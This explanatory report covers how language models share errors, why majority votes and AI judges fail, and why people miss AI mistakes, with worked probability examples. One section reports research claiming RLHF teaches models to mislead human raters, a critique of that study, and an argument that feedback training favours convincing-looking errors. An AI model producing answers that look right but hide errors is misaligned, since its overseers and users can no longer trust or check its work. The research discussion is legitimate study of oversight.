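The researcher conceded that the blog post announcing the work had been hasty, and the team revised it to clarify that the measure covers only the relative contribution of variance to error. He maintained that the link with length was extremely robust. As a correlation it probably is, and a user deciding whether to ask again doesn't need to know its cause. But the correlation doesn't show that errors on hard cases are generally random. In Cicek and colleagues' ten-fold test of GPT-5 mini, variance accounts for at most about a sixth of the error by the squared-error measure.

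### When different models give the same wrong answer

Bias in one model would matter less if other models had different biases. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), using two public collections of multiple-choice results. One, from Stanford's Helm leaderboard, covers 71 models and about 14,000 questions. The other, from Hugging Face, covers 349 models and about 12,000 questions. When two models on Helm were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

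More accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong, even if they came from different companies. On Helm, a one-standard-deviation increase in either model's accuracy was associated with about five points more agreement, while sharing a developer added only about two. If this still holds, a user who consults the two best models available picks a pair whose errors are especially likely to match.

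Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because wrong options are seldom equally tempting. If 70% of wrong answers to a question go to one option and 15% to each of the other two, two independent test-takers who are both wrong will agree 53.5% of the time. Mistakes in the answer key may also explain part of the trend with accuracy. If 3% of a test's keys are wrong, they can account for at most a tenth of the apparent errors of a model that scores 70%, but up to three tenths for a model that scores 90%. Good models will tend to give the same answer to those questions because it is the right one.

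Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 305 four-option questions to 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so in a vote among the models, the wrong votes would mostly go to one option. The 87% figure overstates the overlap if it includes questions that only one model missed, where agreement is automatic. Some of the errors had a clear direction. When the right answer was "both" or "none of the above", the models tended to choose a specific option that sounded plausible.

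| | Right |
|---|---|
| Average of the 15 models | 74.6% |
| Majority vote of all 15 | 84.3% |
| Best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% |
| Fifteen independent models with 75% accuracy, majority vote | about 98% |

The vote was nearly ten points better than the average model and beat 11 of the 15, so Manrique and colleagues go too far in concluding that voting does not help. It lost to the best four partly because it gave the weakest models equal weight. The comparison with the last row is more telling, because independent errors would have left the vote wrong on about 2% of the questions, and it was wrong on nearly 16%.

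The paper also reports that for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, and infers that the models collectively know the answer. But with four options, fifteen random guesses would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time, so this figure is no evidence for that inference. A few of the hardest questions were also unfair. Two depended on a government resolution that the models had not been given, and another had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

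### Judges and forecasters

Developers often use one model to grade another's work, which fails if the two share a mistake. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared language models with "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no explanation. Both kinds marked essays, dialogues and chatbot replies against written criteria, and the researchers compared their marks with people's. On one decision model's 84 most confident errors, three language models gave the same wrong mark 96.0% of the time. For a second decision model, the figure was 86.5%.

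Rao and Callison-Burch used a better baseline than random choice. They counted how often each language model gave that wrong mark on other items with the same criterion and the same correct mark, which accounts for models that mark harshly. Independent errors would have matched 50.3% and 47.9% of the time. More reasoning effort did not help, and the same companies' more expensive models repeated the first decision model's errors almost as often (94.8%).

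However, many of those errors may be on contested items. Of the 72 confident errors on items that several people had marked, 62 were on items where those people disagreed. On these items, the models may have been agreeing on a defensible minority view. This would not explain the other ten errors, where the people were unanimous.

Adding more judges doesn't necessarily help either. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) tested panels of 5 to 17 models on items from five benchmarks, and the majority vote was wrong on 19% to 37% of them. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test with an answer key, a panel of 17 was wrong on 23%.

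*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested forecasting by asking GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Across pairs of models, the errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro concludes that the three models are in effect a single oracle with some noise, but the correlation is less informative than it looks.

But the study defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Both models' errors therefore contain the same outcome, which makes them correlated even if the forecasts are unrelated. Suppose two forecasters independently pick probabilities at random, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and half of the events happen. The outcome contributes 0.25 to the variance of each forecaster's error and the forecast contributes 0.04,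 so the correlation between their errors is 0.25/0.29, or 0.86. All three models overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias.

### Shared difficulty

Two models may fail the same question because they learned the same misconception or simply because the question is hard. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, go some way towards separating the causes. If two models have error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and the correlation between their errors is *r*, the chance that both are wrong is

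*p*₁*p*₂ + *r* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The first term is how often both models would be wrong if their errors were independent, and the second is the increase due to correlation. With error rates of 10% and 5%, models with independent errors are both wrong 0.5% of the time. If the weaker model is wrong on every case the better one gets wrong, both are wrong 5% of the time.

Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models classify claims as true or false, and counted how often two models labeled the same false claim true. They also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to judge the claims from each model's internal activity. After a correction for the models' bias toward answering yes, pairs of models both labeled 13.3% of the false claims true. If their errors were independent, their error rates would produce an overlap of 9.3%, and correlation added the other 4.0 points. For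 one type of probe, the overlap was 9.1%, of which correlation accounted for 3.7 points. Much of the overlap therefore arises because each model is often wrong.

After this split, the correlation term still includes the effect of shared difficulty. Gorbett and colleagues suggest that shared difficulty is a likely cause of the correlation, but measuring its effect would require comparing errors among items of similar difficulty. The thousand-case example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose two models each get 2% of the easy cases and 45% of the hard ones wrong, and their errors are independent within each group.

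| | Cases both get wrong |
|---|---|
| Easy (900) | 0.4 |
| Hard (100) | 20.3 |
| All cases, as it happens | 20.6 |
| All cases, predicted from each model's overall error rate of 6.3% | 4.0 |

The two models fail together five times as often as their overall error rates predict. Over the whole test, the correlation between their errors is 0.28, even though they share no mistaken beliefs. Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.25 for the models' own answers. Difficulty alone could therefore produce a correlation as large as the one they measured, but no evidence shows that it did.

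Difficulty could not as easily explain why models choose the same wrong option, because a question can be hard without leading everyone who fails it to the same answer. The matching wrong answers in Kim and colleagues' data and in the Colombian test are therefore better evidence of a shared cause than the number of joint failures, even if that cause is a tempting option that would also mislead people.

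The cause makes little difference to somebody using a second model as a check. In the example, if the two models agree on a hard yes-or-no question, the chance that they are right is 0.55²/(0.55² + 0.45²), or about 60%. One model alone would be right 55% of the time, so agreement adds about five percentage points. On an easy question, where the user least needs a check, agreement makes a right answer almost certain.

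In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, choosing the second model from another family did little to reduce shared errors. With one type of probe, it lowered the correlation between the models' errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose slightly.

They also cite research in which a panel of nine leading models provided only about as much information as two independent judges. By the usual formula, *n* judges whose errors have a correlation of *r* are equivalent to *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones, so nine are equivalent to two when *r* is about 0.44. At that correlation, even a hundred judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.3 independent ones.

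Asking a question in reverse can reveal some shared errors without an answer key. If a model agrees that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and also that it is larger, one of those answers must be wrong. After correction for the models' tendency to say yes, such contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the errors that pairs of models shared, depending on the type of claim. The check misses cases where a model answers both versions wrong, because those answers are consistent with each other.

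### A hundred errors planted in psychology papers

The best evidence that different models catch different errors comes from *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026). Litvak planted ten errors in each of ten open-access psychology papers, some by altering the text and some by deleting necessary information. Leading models and two commercial reviewing tools then reviewed the papers. A language model matched their comments to the planted errors, and Litvak spot-checked the matches.

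The best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, caught 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst caught 30. All the systems together caught 93, but running the same model three times turned up no further errors. This suggests that a model's failures are mostly systematic and that other models often don't share them.

The gain from pooling is real, but it doesn't show that the systems failed independently. If the eleven systems Litvak lists had missed errors independently, their catch rates imply that the best two together would have caught about 90 of the 100 errors, and that the chance of all eleven missing any particular error would have been about one in 6,500. Yet all eleven missed the same seven errors, all of them omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged its absence.

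Pooling also succeeds here under a looser rule than voting, because an error counts as caught if a single system mentions it, whereas a vote needs most of them to be right. The eleven systems made 3,641 comments between them, about 364 for each paper, and Litvak did not measure how many were false alarms. An editor who had to read them all would have more planted errors pointed out than with any one system, but might well overlook them among the other comments. The planted errors may also differ from the ones that psychologists make.

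### How a model can vary while many models lean the same way

Hägele and colleagues compared one model's attempts with one another and found that errors become more random with longer reasoning. Kim and colleagues compared different models' answers and found that models share their errors. Both findings can hold at once because they describe different comparisons. Suppose fifteen models face a hard question with one tempting wrong answer, and on any attempt each model has a 40% chance of giving the right answer and a 60% chance of giving the tempting one. Each model's answers would vary between attempts, but any two models that were both wrong would give the same wrong answer.

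A user who asks one of these models the same question ten times will get about four right answers and six wrong ones. The model is unreliable in the sense that 40% of its squared error is random. A user who asks all fifteen models once will typically get the same wrong answer from nine of them, and the majority will be wrong 79% of the time, so the models as a group are biased toward the wrong answer.

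The type of task probably affects whether systematic or random errors dominate. Long reasoning gives a model many chances to slip. If each of twenty steps has a 2% chance of a slip, only 67% of attempts finish without one. The slips will often fall in different places and lead to different wrong answers, so repeating the problem and taking the most common answer should help. A short question of law or fact offers fewer chances to slip, so errors more often come from the model having learned something false or giving too much weight to a wrong option. Both faults will persist on the next attempt.

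The evidence fits this division only roughly. GPT-5 mini's repeated errors on business hypotheses and the matching wrong options on Colombian law fit it, since both occurred on short questions. But Toloka compared two labs' models on long tasks and found that they often made identical errors, which random slips would not explain. Reviewing a paper is also a long task, and a model's misses on it persisted across three runs.

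Varied answers to the same question are a useful warning of error, but consistent answers are only weak evidence that a model is right. If a model gives three different answers in five attempts, at least two of the attempts are wrong. If it gives the same answer five times and a second model agrees, the user has ruled out a random slip, but both models may be making the same systematic error. A human check has some advantage over a second model because people's errors overlap less with the first model's, provided the person looks for errors.

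## Why users fail to notice the errors

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured how much people's errors overlap with a model's on 3,957 questions, such as whether a chatbot is lying or an AI agent's plan is unsafe. People's errors correlated with models' errors at about 0.41, while Claude Sonnet's errors correlated with Gemini's at 0.60. On 12.7% of the questions, people working without AI were right and Sonnet was wrong.

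But those people had not seen Sonnet's answer. Most users judge an answer after reading it, often on a subject they know little about and after many good answers in a row from the same model. All three conditions make errors harder to notice.

### Checking takes skill

People often ask a model a question because they can't answer it themselves, and the knowledge they lack is often what they would need to check the reply. Zhou and colleagues' second survey fits this explanation, since the only tasks on which people seldom accepted wrong answers were ones where checking takes little effort.

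In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied what people do when they try to check an AI's work. Thirty-six programmers used a coding agent, an AI tool that writes and edits programs, on six short tasks each. In two of the six, the agent's program contained a "silent defect", a mistake that the supplied tests missed. The participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 79% of the cases where they failed to fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the program at 4 or 5 out of 5.

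One program was supposed to keep a running total of a member's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the error. A user who entered a charge and an equal refund would notice immediately, because the total should be zero.

| How far the participant got | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did more than run the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
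| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(Participants fixed the other two defects without going through all these steps.) The biggest drop is between the first two rows. Nearly everyone made some extra effort, but in many cases they only reran an example or asked the agent to "check" its own work, without an idea of what might be wrong. In five cases, the evidence was on the screen and the participant misread it.

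Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. These figures are rough because the study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. The less experienced participants were not correspondingly less confident. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The overall rate of 39% also depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted, since the share fixed ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another.

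A clearer display may not make up for a user's lack of skill. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that set out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Users found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

### An answer in place of "I don't know"

Someone who can't check an answer can still decline to use it. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether people do in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They chose details that people seldom write about online, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, answered incorrectly almost every time. Participants could always leave a question unanswered.

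In the last three experiments, some participants earned ten cents for a right answer, lost ten for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table gives ranges where the experiments differed.

| | No AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know", first two experiments | 36–44% | 3–6% |
| "I don't know", last three, no money at stake | 17–35% | 1–2% |
| "I don't know", last three, money at stake | 21–41% | 2–8% |
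| Right answers, last three, no money at stake | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Right answers, last three, money at stake | 27–33% | 14–17% |
| Confidence out of 100, no money at stake | 29.6 | 75.9 |

People with access to the AI answered more questions but got fewer right. The advice must therefore have replaced some answers that would have been right, as well as leading people to answer when they would otherwise have said "I don't know". In the final experiment, the AI's answer appeared unrequested, as it does above many search results, and people said "I don't know" just as rarely.

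Participants were more careful when money was at stake, but still not careful enough. When they had to ask for the advice, they did so on about 4.5 to 4.9 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 to 5.4 without payments, and they were right more often. In the first experiment with payments, participants with AI got 17% right and declined 2%, so 81% of their responses were wrong. They gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one, so they lost an average of 6.4 cents a question, or 38 cents over all six, when they could have lost nothing by declining every question.

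The experiments show that a fluent answer can make people fairly sure of something false when they would otherwise have admitted they didn't know. They don't show that following AI advice is foolish in general. It makes sense to follow an adviser that is usually right, and Marcoccia and colleagues deliberately picked questions that the AI in their experiments usually got wrong. Several leading models often got most of the same questions right. The subject was also trivial and the stakes were small.

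### Research that confirms a wrong answer

Users who look things up should catch more errors than users who rely on intuition. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 106 freelancers 48 two-option questions about surgery, contract law, the law of evidence and Lojban, an invented language. Each question came with an answer and an explanation from an early version of GPT-4, which the freelancers knew was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They then researched each question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also had a list of points to look up, written by GPT-4.

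The AI's answers were right 75% of the time. The freelancers' final answers were right 74% of the time without the list and 73% with it. Someone who accepted every AI answer without checking would have got 36 of the 48 right, while the freelancers got about 35 right after about 16 hours of research.

Researching the questions also made the freelancers more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong and even when a right answer earned them a $15 bonus. Their confidence rose less when the answer was wrong, so the research had some value, but on the whole they found reasons to believe what they had already read. Ten other people researched the questions without seeing any AI answer and were right 73% of the time. Two of those ten did better than all 106 freelancers, although two others did worse than nearly all of them.

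Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became surer of the conclusion whenever they found support for any of the claims leading to it. Suppose an explanation makes ten claims, and only the one that decides the answer is false. A reader who carefully checks three at random has a 70% chance of finding all three true, which would seem to confirm the wrong answer.

Users may notice more errors if they see arguments for both sides. In an earlier experiment with 192 people and the older GPT-3.5, some participants read the model's arguments for both options before questioning it. When the model's own answer was wrong, they were right more often than the other participants, though their overall accuracy was not clearly better.

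Wrong answers can be convincing even when people can't tell which answer the AI ranked first. Shi and colleagues showed people up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet, each with a short reason, in random order. When Sonnet's top-ranked answer was wrong but the right answer was also listed, only 11% of those who picked a listed answer chose the right one on a test of detecting lies, and 16% on a test of emotional intelligence. Picking at random would have been right at least a third of the time. People couldn't see Sonnet's ranking, so they weren't deferring to it. Either the reasons for the wrong answer were more persuasive, or the question misled people in the same way it misled the model.

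### Does training make errors more convincing?

Developers train models partly on human ratings, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If raters reward answers that look right, a model could learn to make wrong answers convincing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reported this effect. After RLHF, the rate at which people misjudged the model's answers rose from 42.9% to 58.5% on reading questions and from 31.3% to 45.7% on programming.

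Those figures are now weak evidence. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy for the model to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They didn't redo the others, and they accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

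*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that when AI writes research, training on human feedback favours work that appears correct to its judges. Selection alone could have this effect, even if the model never learns to hide its errors. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, of which readers would notice 80. Raters mark down the errors they notice, so training removes 72 of those 80 but only four of the other 20. Of the 24 errors left, readers notice eight. The model is safer overall, because 16 errors get past readers instead of 20, but it is also harder to check, because readers now catch only 33% of its errors instead of 80%.

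### Trust learned on easy cases

Suppose a new user of the old version in the thousand-case example checks its answers to 50 easy questions and finds one wrong. The user infers an accuracy of 98%, which is the model's true accuracy on easy cases, although 50 checks alone would be consistent with anything from about 89% to nearly 100%. The user then stops checking and asks 100 hard questions, expecting about two wrong answers. The model is right on only 55% of hard cases, so about 45 of the answers are wrong.

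The user was sensible to stop checking answers to easy questions. If a check takes five minutes and a missed error wastes an hour, then at 98% accuracy the user would spend 250 minutes on checks to save one hour. On hard questions, the user would find an error after about 11 minutes of checking. The user's mistake is to assume that the AI is as accurate on hard questions as on easy ones. More experience with easy questions doesn't correct this, because after 500 of them the user would be even surer of the 98% figure.

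Checking five hard answers would usually expose the problem, because the chance that all five are right is only 5%. But a user who tallies easy and hard answers together may still miss it. If two of the five hard answers and one of 50 easy ones are wrong, the user has still seen 52 right answers out of 55, or 95%.

People adjust their trust when they see errors, though perhaps not by much. In the diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues, a successful diagram paid 50 cents. People bid an average of 27 cents after seeing one error in ten and 21 cents after seeing five. If they bid exactly what the chance was worth, they expected success rates of 54% and 42%. A 40-point fall in the tool's success rate lowered the implied estimate by only 12 points. These estimates are rough because bids also reflect caution and doubts about writing a good prompt.

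Distrust that follows a visible failure may not last long. In some of Dissanayake and colleagues' tasks, the agent's program failed the supplied tests, and a comment pointed out the problem. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the very next task, but 1 of 11 when one task with a correct program came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is suggestive at best. Over the whole experiment, participants were no more likely to catch silent defects after a visible failure than before one.

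Feedback on their own results may have helped more. After three tasks, the participants learned which of their programs had really worked. They fixed 28% of silent defects before this feedback and 51% afterwards, but their confidence hardly changed. Practice could also explain some of the improvement.

Doctors who use decision-support software face the same problem. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch such a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once and when they are at the end of a shift. People can also defer to AI even when they say they distrust it. Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, describes an experiment in which teachers were more likely to accept a wrongly harsh grade if they believed it came from an AI rather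 than a colleague.

### Errors too rare to look for

People who search for something rare often miss it when it appears. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In one artificial baggage-screening task, cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% made people four times as likely to miss it, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. One explanation is that searchers get used to answering "nothing there" and begin to answer too soon. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that the effect also occurs in trained radiologists and airport security staff.

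Searchers' tendency to miss rare targets is hard to eliminate. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier attempts to reduce it, including pairing up searchers and forcing them to respond more slowly. Inserting bursts of trials in which targets were common and searchers got feedback was the only one of seven measures that helped, but it also led searchers to report more targets that were not there.

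This research concerns pictures, and reading a legal memo for a false statement is a different task. Also, people catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, but fewer errors get through as long as the volume of work stays the same. In the baggage task, targets became fifty times rarer and people missed four times as large a share of them, so the number missed per thousand bags fell to about a twelfth.

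Errors can increase even as the error rate falls, if the number of cases grows. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which argues for limits on how much AI output people accept in high-risk fields, gives the example of an agency that reviews applications. If AI triples the number of applications while better screening halves the error rate, harmful approvals rise by half. The paper also cites a finding by Bastani and Cachon that keeping supervisors vigilant costs more as the AI improves. For example, suppose a reviewer earns a bonus for each error found. If the model's accuracy rises from 94% to 99%, the reviewer finds at most one error per hundred answers instead of six, so the bonus has to be six times as large to make the same effort worthwhile.

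In the thousand-case example, a user who has found six errors in a hundred answers to a mix of easy and hard cases may treat the next answer as about 6% likely to be wrong, even if it is for a hard case, where the chance is 45%.

Overworked reviewers miss rare defects even without AI. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited Los Angeles debt cases in which the defendant had not responded. Court attorneys there have about four minutes per case to verify more than a dozen requirements. Six of 92 randomly sampled requests for judgment had defects that should have blocked approval, but the court granted all 92. Time pressure probably explains much of this, but attorneys who seldom find a serious defect also have little reason to expect one.

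### What AI help does to the error-catching rate

Shi and colleagues' results show why overall accuracy is a poor measure of whether people catch errors. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters, some working alone and some with AI help, and used the most common answer among three raters for each question. When the candidate answers came from Sonnet, overall accuracy was 62.5% without AI help and 61.7% with it, but the error-catching rate fell from 36.7% to 20.6%.

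| | People alone | With candidate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Right where Sonnet was right (653 questions) | 498 | 546 |
| Right where Sonnet was wrong (347 questions) | 127 | 71 |
| Right in total | 625 | 617 |

With the help, raters gave 48 more right answers on questions that Sonnet could already answer, but 56 fewer on questions where a person's judgement was most needed. A second method had Gemini break each question into parts, fill in the ones it was confident about and leave the rest to the rater. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but the error-catching rate still fell, from 36.2% to 21.8%. On one set of questions, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts, so the raters were mostly reviewing its work.

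Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how often the model is right. The candidate answers raised accuracy by 7.3 points when Sonnet was right and lowered accuracy by 16.1 points when Sonnet was wrong. If those shifts held elsewhere, the answers would improve overall accuracy only where a model was right more than about 69% of the time. In the thousand-case example, they would add almost seven points on easy cases and subtract about three on hard ones. The average over the whole test would show a gain of nearly six points.

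Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational, so other differences between the groups could explain part of the fall. The advice was one such difference. On two sets of factual questions, the models whose errors they counted could search the web, but the versions that advised the raters could not. Accuracy on one of those sets fell by 26 points when raters saw the candidate answers, and poor advice may be a large part of the reason. The researchers had also selected tasks that are difficult for models.

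AI help does not always hide a model's errors from users. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. Seeing the model's two leading answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points on questions the model got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the smaller gain could be chance. The help therefore did little to expose the model's errors.

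Experts may even give AI predictions too little weight, as Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found with professional radiologists in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. The predictions did not improve the radiologists' judgements on average. The radiologists also treated the predictions as independent of what they themselves had seen. Suppose a radiologist thinks a disease is 50% likely before seeing the scan and 80% likely after, and the AI also reports 80%. If the AI's prediction were independent evidence of the same strength, the combined probability would be 94%. If both judgements rest on the same shadow on the scan, the true figure is much closer to 80%. Someone who undervalues the AI when it disagrees can therefore still be too reassured when it agrees.

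### A court tool whose users caught most of its mistakes

Worledge and colleagues also built an AI assistant for reviewing debt cases and tested it on 66 law students. Each student reviewed 12 cases, deciding whether the filings met seven legal requirements. Those with the assistant judged 5.3 percentage points more of the requirements correctly, on average, and took about a quarter less time. They relied on some of its wrong recommendations but caught most of them.

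Most of the gain in accuracy came from fewer false alarms. One requirement is evidence of the account balance when the original lender wrote off the debt. Of 204 reviews, 14 involved a real defect in that evidence. The published rates imply that students working alone found 11 of the 14 and wrongly rejected about 26 sound filings, while students with the assistant found 12 and wrongly rejected about nine. For a debtor, one more defect found may matter more than 17 fewer false alarms, but there were too few defects to measure that benefit well.

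Several features made this assistant easier to check than the AI in the other experiments:

- It supported each recommendation with passages from the case file, which the student could open on the original page. The software kept only quotations that it could find in the file, so it could not invent one. Checking whether a quoted date answers the question is much quicker than finding the date in about 55 pages.
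- It split each case into narrow yes-or-no questions. Many of Dissanayake and colleagues' programmers didn't know what to test, and a checklist tells the reviewer exactly that.
- The students had some legal knowledge and 80 minutes of training. Working alone, they were already right on 78% to 97% of cases, depending on the requirement, so they were often able to recognize a bad recommendation.
- They had up to ten minutes per case, more than twice what court attorneys have.

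Both groups had the checklist, the training and the ten minutes, so those can't explain why the group with the assistant did better. They may explain why that group could catch the assistant's mistakes. The experiment didn't test the features separately, but Shi and colleagues cite earlier work that suggests the quotations mattered, because people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw the evidence it had found without its verdict.

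The assistant still had some of the same effect as the candidate answers in Shi and colleagues' study. When its recommendation was wrong, students who had seen it tended to be right somewhat less often than students who had not. But the assistant was right 87% to 98% of the time, depending on the requirement, so students gained more from its correct recommendations than they lost from its wrong ones.

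## When to challenge an answer, and how

Most users can't check every answer, so they have to choose which ones to check and how. Checking takes time and sometimes replaces a right answer with a wrong one, whether the user looks up a source or just asks the model if it is sure.

### When a check is worthwhile

The decision depends on five quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the answer is wrong.
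- *d* is the chance that the check corrects a wrong answer.
- *f* is the chance that the check overturns a right answer.
- *L* is the loss from acting on a wrong answer.
- *c* is the cost of the check.

A check corrects a wrong answer with probability *p* × *d*, which saves *L*. It overturns a right answer with probability (1 − *p*) × *f*, which costs *L*. Checking is therefore worthwhile on average when

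*p·d·L* − (1 − *p*)·*f·L* > *c*

Suppose *d* is 0.4, *f* is 0.1, a wrong answer costs $1,000, and the check takes $50 worth of time. The old version in the thousand-case example is wrong on 45% of hard cases and 2% of easy ones.

| | Hard case (*p* = 0.45) | Easy case (*p* = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| Saved by correcting a wrong answer | $180 | $8 |
| Lost by overturning a right answer | $55 | $98 |
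| Cost of the check | $50 | $50 |
| Average result | gain of $75 | loss of $140 |

The break-even value of *p* is (*f* + *c*/*L*)/(*d* + *f*), which is 30% here. Even if *c* were zero, the check would do harm whenever *p* was below *f*/(*d* + *f*), or 20%. A user who challenged all 1,000 answers this way would correct about 25 of the 63 errors but overturn about 94 right answers, more than doubling the number of errors. Challenging only the 100 hard cases would reduce the errors to about 50.

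Lowering *f* makes a check useful in many more cases. If *f* were 0.01 instead of 0.1, the break-even point would fall from 30% to about 15%. The rule slightly undervalues checks, because a check that only raises doubts can still lead the user to ask an expert or wait.

### Estimating the chance of an error

Nobody can observe *p* for a single answer, but a user can start from the model's record on similar questions and then look for signs that this answer is riskier than most.

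Disagreement among experts is one sign that an AI's answer may be wrong. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) compared four models with human raters who graded essays in French. The raters gave exactly the same grade 78% of the time on essays that all four models graded correctly, and 63% of the time on essays that all four got wrong. The sign is weak, because the raters usually agreed even where every model failed.

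When people disagree because of careless slips, their disagreement doesn't help identify which AI answers to challenge. On the elementary prompts of *Humanity's First Exam*, 13 of 18 models did worse on prompt families whose original prompt all four human raters had solved than on families where one rater had failed. A reviewer attributed 244 of the 248 human errors to the raters rather than to the prompts or the answer key.

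On more demanding work, human errors are a somewhat better guide to where AI will fail. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) tested people and models on questions about collections of documents. People and Gemini 3 Pro were each right about 82% of the time. The published agreement between them implies that Gemini was wrong on about 38% of the questions people got wrong and 14% of the rest. Still, about six in ten of Gemini's errors were on questions people got right.

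Another reason to challenge an answer is that it depends on an unusual fact. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that the older model GPT-4.1 got 94.0% of school mathematics problems right but only 38.3% of the short factual questions in SimpleQA. That fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that models make more errors on facts that rarely appear in their training text. But the two tests differ in other ways, and a model that can search the web may look the fact up. Users may also misjudge what is unusual, because a fact that is new to them may appear on thousands of web pages.

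A third sign is an answer that changes when the user rewords the question. Faghih and colleagues gave 13 models several wordings of each question. Average accuracy usually changed by five percentage points or less, but for some models the answers to up to 23% of the questions switched between right and wrong.

*Is This Your Final Answer?* (Wu, Jiang and Aragam, 2026) measured how well such changes separate right answers from wrong ones. The table gives the average AUROC over 16 models (0.5 is chance).

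| Signal | Lowest of six tests | Highest of six tests |
|---|---|---|
| The model's stated confidence | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Same answer after rewording | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Same answer when asked again | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| Same answer after adding a neutral sentence | 0.60 | 0.92 |

On all six tests, adding a neutral sentence was the most informative method, and rewording was slightly less informative than plain repetition. In one example, the researchers put a remark about tourists at a castle before a sum about visitors to Buckingham Palace. They sampled 30 answers per question, so a user who tries two or three will get a much less reliable result. An added sentence can also cause an error, as the irrelevant passages did in Akimitsu's economics exam, so a change in the answer doesn't show which version is right.

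All these methods fail when a model repeats the same wrong answer. Careless rewording can also change the question's meaning, and then the answer should change too.

A user could estimate *p* from such a sign. Suppose a model answers 10% of a certain kind of question incorrectly, and rewording the question changes 60% of its wrong answers and 15% of its right ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 60 wrong ones and 135 right ones change. An answer that changes is therefore 31% likely to be wrong, and one that stays the same is 5% likely to be wrong. With the costs in the worked example, only the answer that changes is worth checking, and only barely.

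### Why "are you sure?" is a poor test

Asking a model whether it is sure takes almost no effort, so the value of asking depends on *d* and *f*. According to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), ten models in a 2023 experiment changed their answers an average of 46% of the time when asked this question. Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, counted the good and bad changes separately for four models on 200 mathematics and reasoning questions. The last column gives the break-even point for a check that takes no effort.

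| Model | Wrong answers corrected (*d*) | Right answers dropped (*f*) | Worth asking if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7 of 31 (23%) | 2 of 169 (1%) | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10 of 69 (14%) | 9 of 131 (7%) | 32% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 12 of 127 (9%) | 6 of 73 (8%) | 47% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 of 67 (9%) | 72 of 133 (54%) | 86% |

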